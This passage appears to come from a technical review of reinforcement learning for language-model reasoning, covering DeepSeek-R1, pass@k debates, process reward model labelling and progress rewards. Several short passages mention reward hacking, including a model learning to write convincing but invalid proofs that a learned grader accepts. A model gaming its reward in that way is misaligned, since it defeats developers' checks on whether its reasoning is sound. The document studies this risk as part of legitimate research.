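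R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains made by rewriting R1-Zero's successful solutions. They then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and added rewards for keeping to one language and for being helpful and harmless.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
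| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1's extra training stages mainly improved general helpfulness, but also programming. They hardly changed the AIME score and made the model worse at the other maths competition and at science. So most of R1's mathematical ability was already present in R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for its answers and format.

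OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published far less about how they train their reasoning models, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they use step rewards.

### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models (PRMs), and they list them among their unsuccessful attempts for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
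- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process.

The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model, while the difficulties with defining and judging reasoning steps are specific to process rewards. DeepSeek's researchers also avoided outcome reward models (ORMs) for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. They used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

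*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the benefits of PRMs were limited compared with the extra computation they required in large-scale training. It also says that PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues. But it gives no accuracy figures for the PRM experiments and says that the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. Its conclusion is best read as a practical judgement by experienced developers who had a reliable alternative for maths and code that took little compute.

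### Does the training add ability?

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new kinds of problem, or it may just solve familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

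Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The model's average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that in maths, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. In a test on only two problems, the base model also gave high probability to the trained model's chains of thought. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a base model's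 existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* says that R1-Zero's base model had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the best. Some of the web pages in the base model's training text also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had none on Minerva.

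Guessing is probably only part of the explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct chain for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they found a correct chain for five of the six clear cases. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is unlikely to do so by luck. Wen and colleagues used a model to judge chains, and that model may have judged the base model's chains more harshly because the writing was less polished.

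Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@k falls but attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

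Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it became unable to solve a larger number that the base model could solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of new ability, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

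Other work from 2026 suggests that the result depends on the stage of training and the starting model. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model went through a "discovery" phase, which expanded the range of problems it could solve, and then a longer "sharpening" phase, which refined its reasoning within that range. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning began directly from a pretraining checkpoint. It suggests that reinforcement learning does no more than sharpen a model if that model has already seen solutions to the same questions. But 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, and the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested had not been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning either.

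Several recent results support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but cut its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what a model writes without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that models mainly lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It proposes protecting these problems during training, but says that adding new solutions requires additional methods, such as process supervision, search or distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions).

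Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A solution that a base model would write once in a million attempts is within its range, but nobody would see it without further training. Answer-based training seems mostly to make solutions already in the model's range more likely, though it also expands that range somewhat early on and on hard problems. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are a poor guide to the limits of the largest systems. They do suggest that flawed habits persist in chains of thought because training selects from reasoning the model already writes, and checking the answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

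### Checking the whole argument

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because they are hard to verify. A proof has no final number to compare with a reference, so the verifier has to check the argument itself.

Formal proof checkers do this for proofs written in a precise language such as Lean. The model writes the proof as code, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the assumptions and earlier results. The reward is still a single 1 or 0 for the whole output, and nobody labels any steps. But the flawed desk solution would get 0, because the checker would reject 4 × 6 = 25. In Wen and colleagues' notation, $b$ is zero for the formal proof, since an invalid proof can't get the reward.

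That guarantee doesn't cover any informal reasoning the model writes before the proof. The formal statement must also match the intended problem, since a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem would still pass. A proof with one bad line gets no more reward than one with fifty, so the model may get little guidance on hard theorems.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from DeepSeek, trains a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The grader reads the whole proof, describes any problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It was trained on proofs scored by experts, and its scores then served as the reward for training a model that writes proofs.

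A grader trained only to match the experts' scores has the same weakness as a solver trained only on answers. The grader can give a bad proof the right score while citing an error that isn't there. DeepSeek's researchers trained another model to check whether the problems the grader described were real and justified the score, and made this check part of the grader's reward. They also had the proof-writing model assess its own proofs and rewarded it for accurate assessments, to encourage it to find and fix mistakes before submitting.

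The resulting model, using a large amount of computation per problem, reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. These results show that training on full arguments can work with a learned grader, despite DeepSeek's earlier worries about reward hacking. Unlike a formal checker, however, a learned grader can accept a convincing but invalid proof, and training then rewards the model for writing such proofs.

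## Obtaining labels for individual steps

A process reward model (PRM) learns from examples of good and bad steps. To make those examples, developers have to decide where each step begins and ends, and then whether it is correct. Human annotators judged correctness for PRM800K, but their time is expensive, so most later work uses rollouts, other models or programs, each of which leads to different kinds of labeling errors.

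### Cutting a chain into steps

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to start a new one at every line break, but models use line breaks inconsistently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions consisted of many short fragments, while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one paragraph. They removed the line breaks and had a language model put in new ones at logical boundaries. The model also changed the text in under 0.5% of cases, so they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

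*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to divide a solution into steps, such as merging neighbouring steps or using the model's confidence to choose where to cut. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) treated any run of consecutive tokens as a possible step and cut each solution into about 16 pieces, on the theory that a PRM doesn't need steps with a clear meaning. That may be true when a program assigns the labels, but a human annotator can't say whether half a sentence is correct.

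Long chains of thought that include self-corrections are harder to divide into steps and label. The solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps, whereas a model like DeepSeek-R1 may write thousands of tokens, including false starts. Suppose a model solves the desk problem like this: "4 × 6 = 25. Wait, 4 × 6 is 24. 24 − 3 = 21. 21 ÷ 3 = 7." Treating the first two sentences as one step hides the error, because the step ends correctly. If they are separate steps, the first is wrong but doesn't affect the final answer.

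Labels that stop at the first error work badly here. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that a PRM trained on PRM800K gets no labelled examples of recovery. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of recent olympiad problems, labels every step and counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier one. By that rule, the last two sentences of the desk chain are correct. But the annotator has to work out which earlier lines each step relies on, which could take a long time in a chain with dozens of abandoned attempts.

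### Human annotators

A human annotator can judge directly whether a step is true and follows from the earlier ones. The main drawback is the expert time this takes, and errors come mainly from the difficulty of the problems. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Even so, the annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues had withheld such solutions from their own annotators.

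Three experts looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded the solutions that never reached three matching verdicts, about 30% of the total. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set of problems, the first three experts had agreed only 47.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for error-free solutions to grade-school problems. The discarded solutions may well include the hardest to judge, so the remaining labels probably make human annotation look more reliable than it is.

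### Rollouts

A program can easily check a final answer, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used such checks to label steps. They gave a model, the completer, a solution up to and including the step in question, and had it finish the solution $N$ times. If the completions end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the reference answer is $a^*$, the step can get a soft or a hard label:

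$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the flawed desk solution, two errors cancel. Suppose 4 of 8 rollouts from the question alone reach the right answer, 7. After "4 × 6 = 25", only 2 of 8 do, because the completer has to correct the error or make another that cancels it. After "25 − 3 = 21", the figure rises to 7 of 8, because the only remaining step is to divide 21 by 3.

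| Last step so far | Rollouts that reach 7 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 25 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| 25 − 3 = 21 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | No |

The hard labels mark both false steps as good because a single success is enough. The soft labels give the first step a low score but the second a high one.

Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the 2-in-8 figure is

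$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

The fall from 4 in 8 to 2 in 8 is a difference of 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.23, so it could easily be chance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many rollouts.

Extra rollouts make soft labels more precise, but they can make hard labels worse. If the completer recovers from a false step 25% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 68% with four rollouts and 90% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. The hard labels agreed with the manual labels 86% of the time with four rollouts, and less often with more.

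Hard problems produce the opposite mistake. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, giving the step a label of 0.

The labels therefore depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger completers, and noticeably worse ones when they removed the questions from the completer's training data. They labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. At five steps per solution, that would require nearly 18 million completions. They say this still costs much less than human annotation.

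### Searching for the first error

A developer who only wants to find the first error doesn't need to test every step. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, it assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half.

Suppose the error is in step 7 of an eight-step solution. Some rollouts succeed after step 4 and after step 6, but none succeed after step 7, so a binary search finds the error in three tests. At eight rollouts per test, this takes 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for testing every step. For $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per test, the number of rollouts falls from $kM$ to about $k \log_2 M$. With eight rollouts per test, a 128-step chain would need 56 rollouts instead of 1,024.

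OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree and searches them for errors one at a time. It prioritises wrong rollouts that start from points where most other rollouts succeed, because these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels using OmegaPRM and 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold difference. Binary search over 16 pieces cuts the number of tests only by a factor of four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

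The search can misplace the first error if the completer recovers from mistakes. In the wrong solution 4 × 6 = 25, 25 − 3 = 22, 22 ÷ 3 = 7.33, the first step is the error. If two of the eight rollouts after that step correct it and none of those after the second step do, the search puts the first error at "25 − 3 = 22", which is correct arithmetic. This problem should become more common as models get better at correcting themselves.

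Luo and colleagues report that their PRM helped raise Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. A plain majority vote over 64 sampled solutions scored 67.2%, so most of the gain came from sampling. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, so the new labels added only about two points.

Rollout labels need a reference answer, so they don't work for proofs or open-ended questions. Some newer methods avoid the computation that rollouts require. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by its statistical connection to the reference answer and reports that a PRM trained this way finds errors better than one trained on rollout labels.

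Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) label steps without rollouts or a reference answer in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*. They use a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and score a step partly by how strongly the model favours the subnetworks it picks. Their PRM matched or beat one trained on rollouts in all 30 comparisons. However, the comparisons measured how much a model's final output improved when the PRM chose where to restart a solution, which is only indirect evidence that the labels were correct.

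### Judge models

A judge model reads a solution and marks any wrong steps, often after writing a critique. It can do this in one pass, without a reference answer or a set of completions for each step. In one ProcessBench example, a solution relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, substitutes θ = 30°, gets opposite signs for the two sides, and correctly identifies that step as the first error.

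Language models used as judges typically err by accepting bad reasoning. On olympiad problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly accepted 92.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 38.7% of the flawed ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own judge, which got worse at catching errors as the problems got harder.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models that write a critique usually judge better than models that output only a score, but take more compute to run. They also find that better problem solvers tend to be better judges. A judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on problems it can't solve. One remedy is to train it on critiques from a stronger model, as *R-PRM* (2025) does.

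### Execution and symbolic checks

When a step is a calculation, a program can check it with very little computation. A calculator would show that "4 × 6 = 25" and "25 − 3 = 21" are wrong and that "21 ÷ 3 = 7" is right. The 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues describes two more advanced systems. FOVER labels steps with formal tools such as the theorem prover Isabelle, and CodePRM gets labels for programming steps by running code.

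These checks are rarely wrong about what they cover, but they may cover too little. A calculator would also accept "21 ÷ 4 = 5.25", although the school has three rooms, not four. Most of the invalid chains that Puduppully and colleagues found had this kind of error. A formal tool can catch such errors, but only if someone first translates the problem and the step correctly into formal language.

Tests for code have a similar limit. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu et al., 2025) gives the example of a slow sorting program that passes every test. Its method runs each draft of a program, and a model then scores the reasoning using both the results and its own critique. The scores guide a search, but the same approach could produce training labels. The model often writes the tests too, and the paper acknowledges that such tests don't always measure code quality.

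### Measuring who finds the errors

ProcessBench is the standard test of whether a PRM or judge can find errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested has to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. If it is right on a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is

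$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that accepts every solution finds no errors ($a = 0$) and scores zero. A judge that finds 38.7% of the errors and accepts 92.6% of the sound solutions scores 54.6%.

| Model | How it works | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B) | Trained on rollout labels | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (7B) | Trained on human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 |
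| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge that reasons at length | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7B) | Trained where rollouts and a judge agree | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (72B) | The same | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Judge that reasons at length | 87.9 |

These scores date from December 2024 and January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini is now far behind the best models, which would probably score higher. More recent leaderboards, such as the one in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), focus on open reward models.

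Small differences between papers mean little, since Gan and colleagues measured the 7B Qwen PRM at 70.5 rather than the 73.5 reported elsewhere. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested models that derive step scores from how outcome training changes each token's probability. These models had consistently higher F1 scores when each step's score was calculated from only that step's tokens instead of all tokens up to that point.

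### Chance of success versus truth

Rollouts estimate how likely the completer is to reach the right answer after a given step. Human annotators, judges and symbolic checks assess whether the step itself is true. The two kinds of label often agree, but a false step, such as "25 − 3 = 21", can have a high chance of leading to the right answer, and a true step can have a low one if it begins an argument that the completer can't finish.

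In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much this matters. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from rollouts, a judge and human annotators. They ran each PRM on ProcessBench and had it pick the best of eight solutions to problems from seven maths tests.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
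|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was much better at finding errors, despite having the least data, but slightly worse at picking right answers. None of the PRMs did better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions, so the comparison between those two methods is fair. The human labels came from different solutions, which could explain part of their advantage in finding errors.

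Rollout labels gave the highest F1 of the three on the easier GSM8K problems (74.0), but the lowest on the harder Omni-MATH problems (19.8, compared with 36.1 for the judge and 44.3 for human labels). This is probably because, on hard problems, the completer more often fails after a correct step and more often reaches the right answer after a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that testing a PRM by having it pick the best of several solutions is misleading, because the PRM gets credit for choosing a right answer with bad reasoning. In their test on ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both mainly measured final answers, which may explain why they found their rollout labels better than PRM800K.

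The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. But multiplying the soft labels in the desk example gives 0.25 × 0.875 ≈ 0.22, although the estimated chance of success after the second step is 0.875. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels chose better when they used only the last score, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for PRMs trained on the other labels.

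The Qwen team kept only the examples where rollouts and a judge model placed the error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then used larger datasets filtered the same way to train the Qwen PRMs that scored 73.5 and 78.3.

Of the thresholds tested for rollout labels, the best was to count a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeded, even though this mislabels some steps. A stricter rule would presumably reject too many correct steps on hard problems. After filtering, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Luo and colleagues found the reverse without such a filter, with 70.1% accuracy for soft labels and 63.3% for hard ones, so the best choice probably depends on how noisy the labels are.

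### Combining a few step labels with many outcome labels

Gan and colleagues try to get more out of scarce human labels by adding cheap outcome labels. Their method, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), treats a chain as either valid or containing an unresolved error after each step. For step $t$, the PRM predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step makes a valid chain invalid, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it makes an invalid chain valid again. The probability that the chain is valid after step $t$ is then

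$$p_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 1$$

For example, a chain might begin "4 × 6 = 25. Wait, 4 × 6 is 24." If the first step has a break probability of 0.9, $p_1$ is 0.1. If the second step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, $p_2$ is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.91. Without the repair term, the score could never rise from one step to the next.

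A step label trains the PRM to predict $p_t$ at that step. An outcome label applies only to the last $p_t$, but this depends on all the earlier break and repair probabilities, so training adjusts those too. Gan and colleagues used 20% of PRM800K and three outcome-labeled solutions for every step-labeled one.

RSP scored 65.8 on ProcessBench when trained on both step and outcome labels, compared with 58.3 with step labels alone and 56.2 with outcome labels alone. The 7B Qwen PRM, which had far more step labels, scored 70.5. For choosing among finished solutions, outcome labels alone were almost as good as the combination (74.2% versus 74.4%). This fits the Qwen team's finding that how well a model picks right answers is a poor measure of how well it finds errors.

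RSP has little direct evidence about repairs because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error. It has to learn about repairs mainly from outcomes, which can be misleading. The flawed desk solution ends in 7, so its outcome label would mark the final state as valid, and RSP might learn to treat the incorrect step "25 − 3 = 21" as a repair. Gan and colleagues use outcome data filtered by another reward model to make such cases less common.

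It is also unclear how much RSP tracks errors from step to step. Removing the repair term lowered performance on ProcessBench by only 1.3 points, but that benchmark tests only whether a model finds the first error, so it gives little credit for recognising repairs. A change in $p_{t-1}$ is multiplied by $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$ when it carries over to $p_t$, and the median value of this factor was 0.092. After two steps, less than 1% of the original change remains, so the score mostly reflects a new judgement of the text so far. But preventing outcome labels from adjusting the earlier steps lowered performance by 4 points, which suggests that the link between steps is useful during training even if it is weak.

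## Turning step scores into training updates

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives the line "4 × 6 = 25" a score of 0.25. To turn that score into a training update, the trainer must decide how much to raise or lower the probability of each token in the line. The same score might be better on a hard problem than on an easy one. The trainer must also decide whether a step deserves credit for what the model wrote after it, since an early step can set up the later ones or ruin them.

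In a policy gradient method, both decisions come down to choosing a weight $A_t$ for every token:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

A positive weight makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

### Spreading and summing

The simplest choice is to apply one outcome reward to the whole solution. GRPO does this by giving every token of solution $i$ that solution's advantage, so $A_{i,t} = A_i$.

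*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, also describes a version for step scores. A PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The trainer normalises these scores and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps:

$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j}-\text{mean}(\mathbf R)}{\text{std}(\mathbf R)} \qquad\qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_{j\,\ge\,\text{step}(t)} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

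Here $\mathbf R$ contains all the step scores in the group, and $\text{step}(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$. Earlier steps receive credit for later scores because they affect everything that follows.

The flawed desk solution shows how much the choice matters. In the earlier rollouts, the chance of reaching 7 was 0.5 before the first line. The table gives the chance after each line, and each line's credit before any comparison with other solutions. Progress, in the last column, is how much a step changes the chance of success.

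| Step | True? | Chance of success afterwards | Outcome reward | Sum of own and later scores | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 25 | No | 0.25 | 1 | 2.125 | −0.25 |
| 25 − 3 = 21 | No | 0.875 | 1 | 1.875 | +0.625 |
| 21 ÷ 3 = 7 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.125 |

The first line is false and halves the chance of success, yet it has the largest sum, because all the scores are positive and its sum includes every one of them. Normalising the scores partly corrects this. If the step scores in the group have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the three normalised scores are −1.17, 0.92 and 1.33, and the sums are 1.08, 2.25 and 1.33. The first line still gets a positive weight, because the good scores after it outweigh its own. Sums also grow with the number of above-average steps, which can encourage padding.

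*DeepSeekMath* reports that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with step scores gave better results on two maths benchmarks than training it with a single score per solution. A learned reward model supplied the scores in both cases. The paper warns that such updates rely completely on the reward, and cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that automatically labelled PRMs had until then improved reinforcement learning results by only 1–2%.

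### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues blame these small gains partly on what the scores measure. A chance of success mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. If the model merely restated the desk problem, its chance of success would stay at 0.5, and the restatement would earn a score of 0.5 for achieving nothing. They propose rewarding the change instead:

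$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $s_h$ is the question plus the text before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the step itself. $Q^{\mu}$ is the chance that a model $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step $h$.

In the desk example, the three changes are −0.25, +0.625 and +0.125. They add up to 0.5, which is the final result (1 for success) minus the initial chance of success (0.5).

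Progress rewards can also credit the correct steps in a failed solution. Take the chain 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 3 = 21, 21 ÷ 3 = 8, and suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after the first line, 0.95 after the second and 0 after the third. The progress rewards are +0.4, +0.05 and −0.95, so training penalizes only the division, whereas an outcome reward would make all three lines less likely.

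However, the largest progress reward in the flawed solution goes to "25 − 3 = 21", a false step that happens to cancel the first error. Correctness labels would penalise it. Setlur and colleagues accept this kind of result because they want step rewards to produce right answers, and they think a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover one. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants valid chains. Progress rewards reduce the problem by penalising the first false line, which an outcome reward would not do here. If that line becomes rarer, so do the chains in which a second error helps.

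Setlur and colleagues add progress to the outcome reward, so the weight on a step becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the progress term. Each step gets only its own progress. If it also got the progress of later steps, most of the terms would cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the chance of success before the step. The three lines would then get 0.5, 0.75 and 0.125, which is just an outcome reward with a different baseline for each step.

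### Choosing the prover

The model being trained can't usefully serve as its own prover. Progress measured under that model is $Q^{\pi}$ minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the next step. Subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average update, so the progress term would only multiply the outcome signal by $1+\alpha$.

A very weak prover doesn't help distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it fails from almost every position. A very strong one doesn't either, because it succeeds from almost every position, correcting mistakes such as "4 × 6 = 25" along the way. Setlur and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers. Progress rewards helped only when the prover had intermediate strength.

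One way to adjust the strength is to give the original model several attempts and count a success if any of them is right, as pass@k does. Suppose that on a hard problem the model succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one. With four attempts, these rates rise to 34% and 8%, and the gap grows from 8 points to about 27. On the desk problem, 32 attempts would raise both 0.5 and 0.25 to more than 0.999, so the first error would receive almost no penalty.

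Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one idealised update improves the model. The bound is higher when the prover's progress varies widely across the steps the model might take, and lower when the steps that are good for the prover differ greatly from those that are good for the model. The prover doesn't have to be better than the model at solving problems. In their training experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models.

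These experiments used Google's Gemma models on the MATH problems. Progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% compared with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures of more than 6% and a five- to sixfold reduction. The smaller model also solved over 7% more problems when it had up to 128 attempts at each. When trained with outcome rewards alone, it did worse at 64 or more attempts than it had after its initial fine-tuning. This is some evidence that step rewards can limit the loss of variety that outcome training often causes.

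The sixfold saving doesn't include the compute used to produce the step scores. These came from a verifier trained to predict the prover's chance of success. Its training data included over 300,000 partial solutions with about 20 rollouts each, or some six million completions. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, which is only 320,000 solutions if each item in a batch was one solution. The verifier can be reused across runs, but a developer who needs only one run might use more compute on labels than on training. The solutions were also at most 512 tokens long, so the result may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens.

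### Getting token rewards from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes a way to avoid step labels. It trains an outcome reward model (ORM) in the form of a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and compares its probabilities with those of a fixed reference model. The score for a whole solution is $\beta \log\big(\pi_\phi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The probability of a solution is a product of token probabilities, so this score is a sum of token rewards:

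$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training $\pi_\phi$ requires only finished solutions and a check of their answers. It raises the total reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones, and each token's reward is its share of the total. Suppose that after "4 × 6 =" the reference model gives "25" a probability of 0.3 and $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the reward for "25" is 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about −0.055. If the reference model gives "24" a probability of 0.6 and $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.8, its reward is about +0.014. The rewards depend on the two models' probabilities, so they can't be calculated from the success chances in the desk table alone.

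Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built this idea into a training method called PRIME. The reward model and the model in training both start as copies of the reference model, so every token reward is zero at first. At each stage, the model writes four solutions to each question, a program grades the outcomes, and the reward model learns from the grades. For $K$ solutions to a question, token $t$ of solution $i$ gets the weight

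$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\gamma^{\,s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y^i_s)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] \;+\; r_o(y^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_o(y^j)$$

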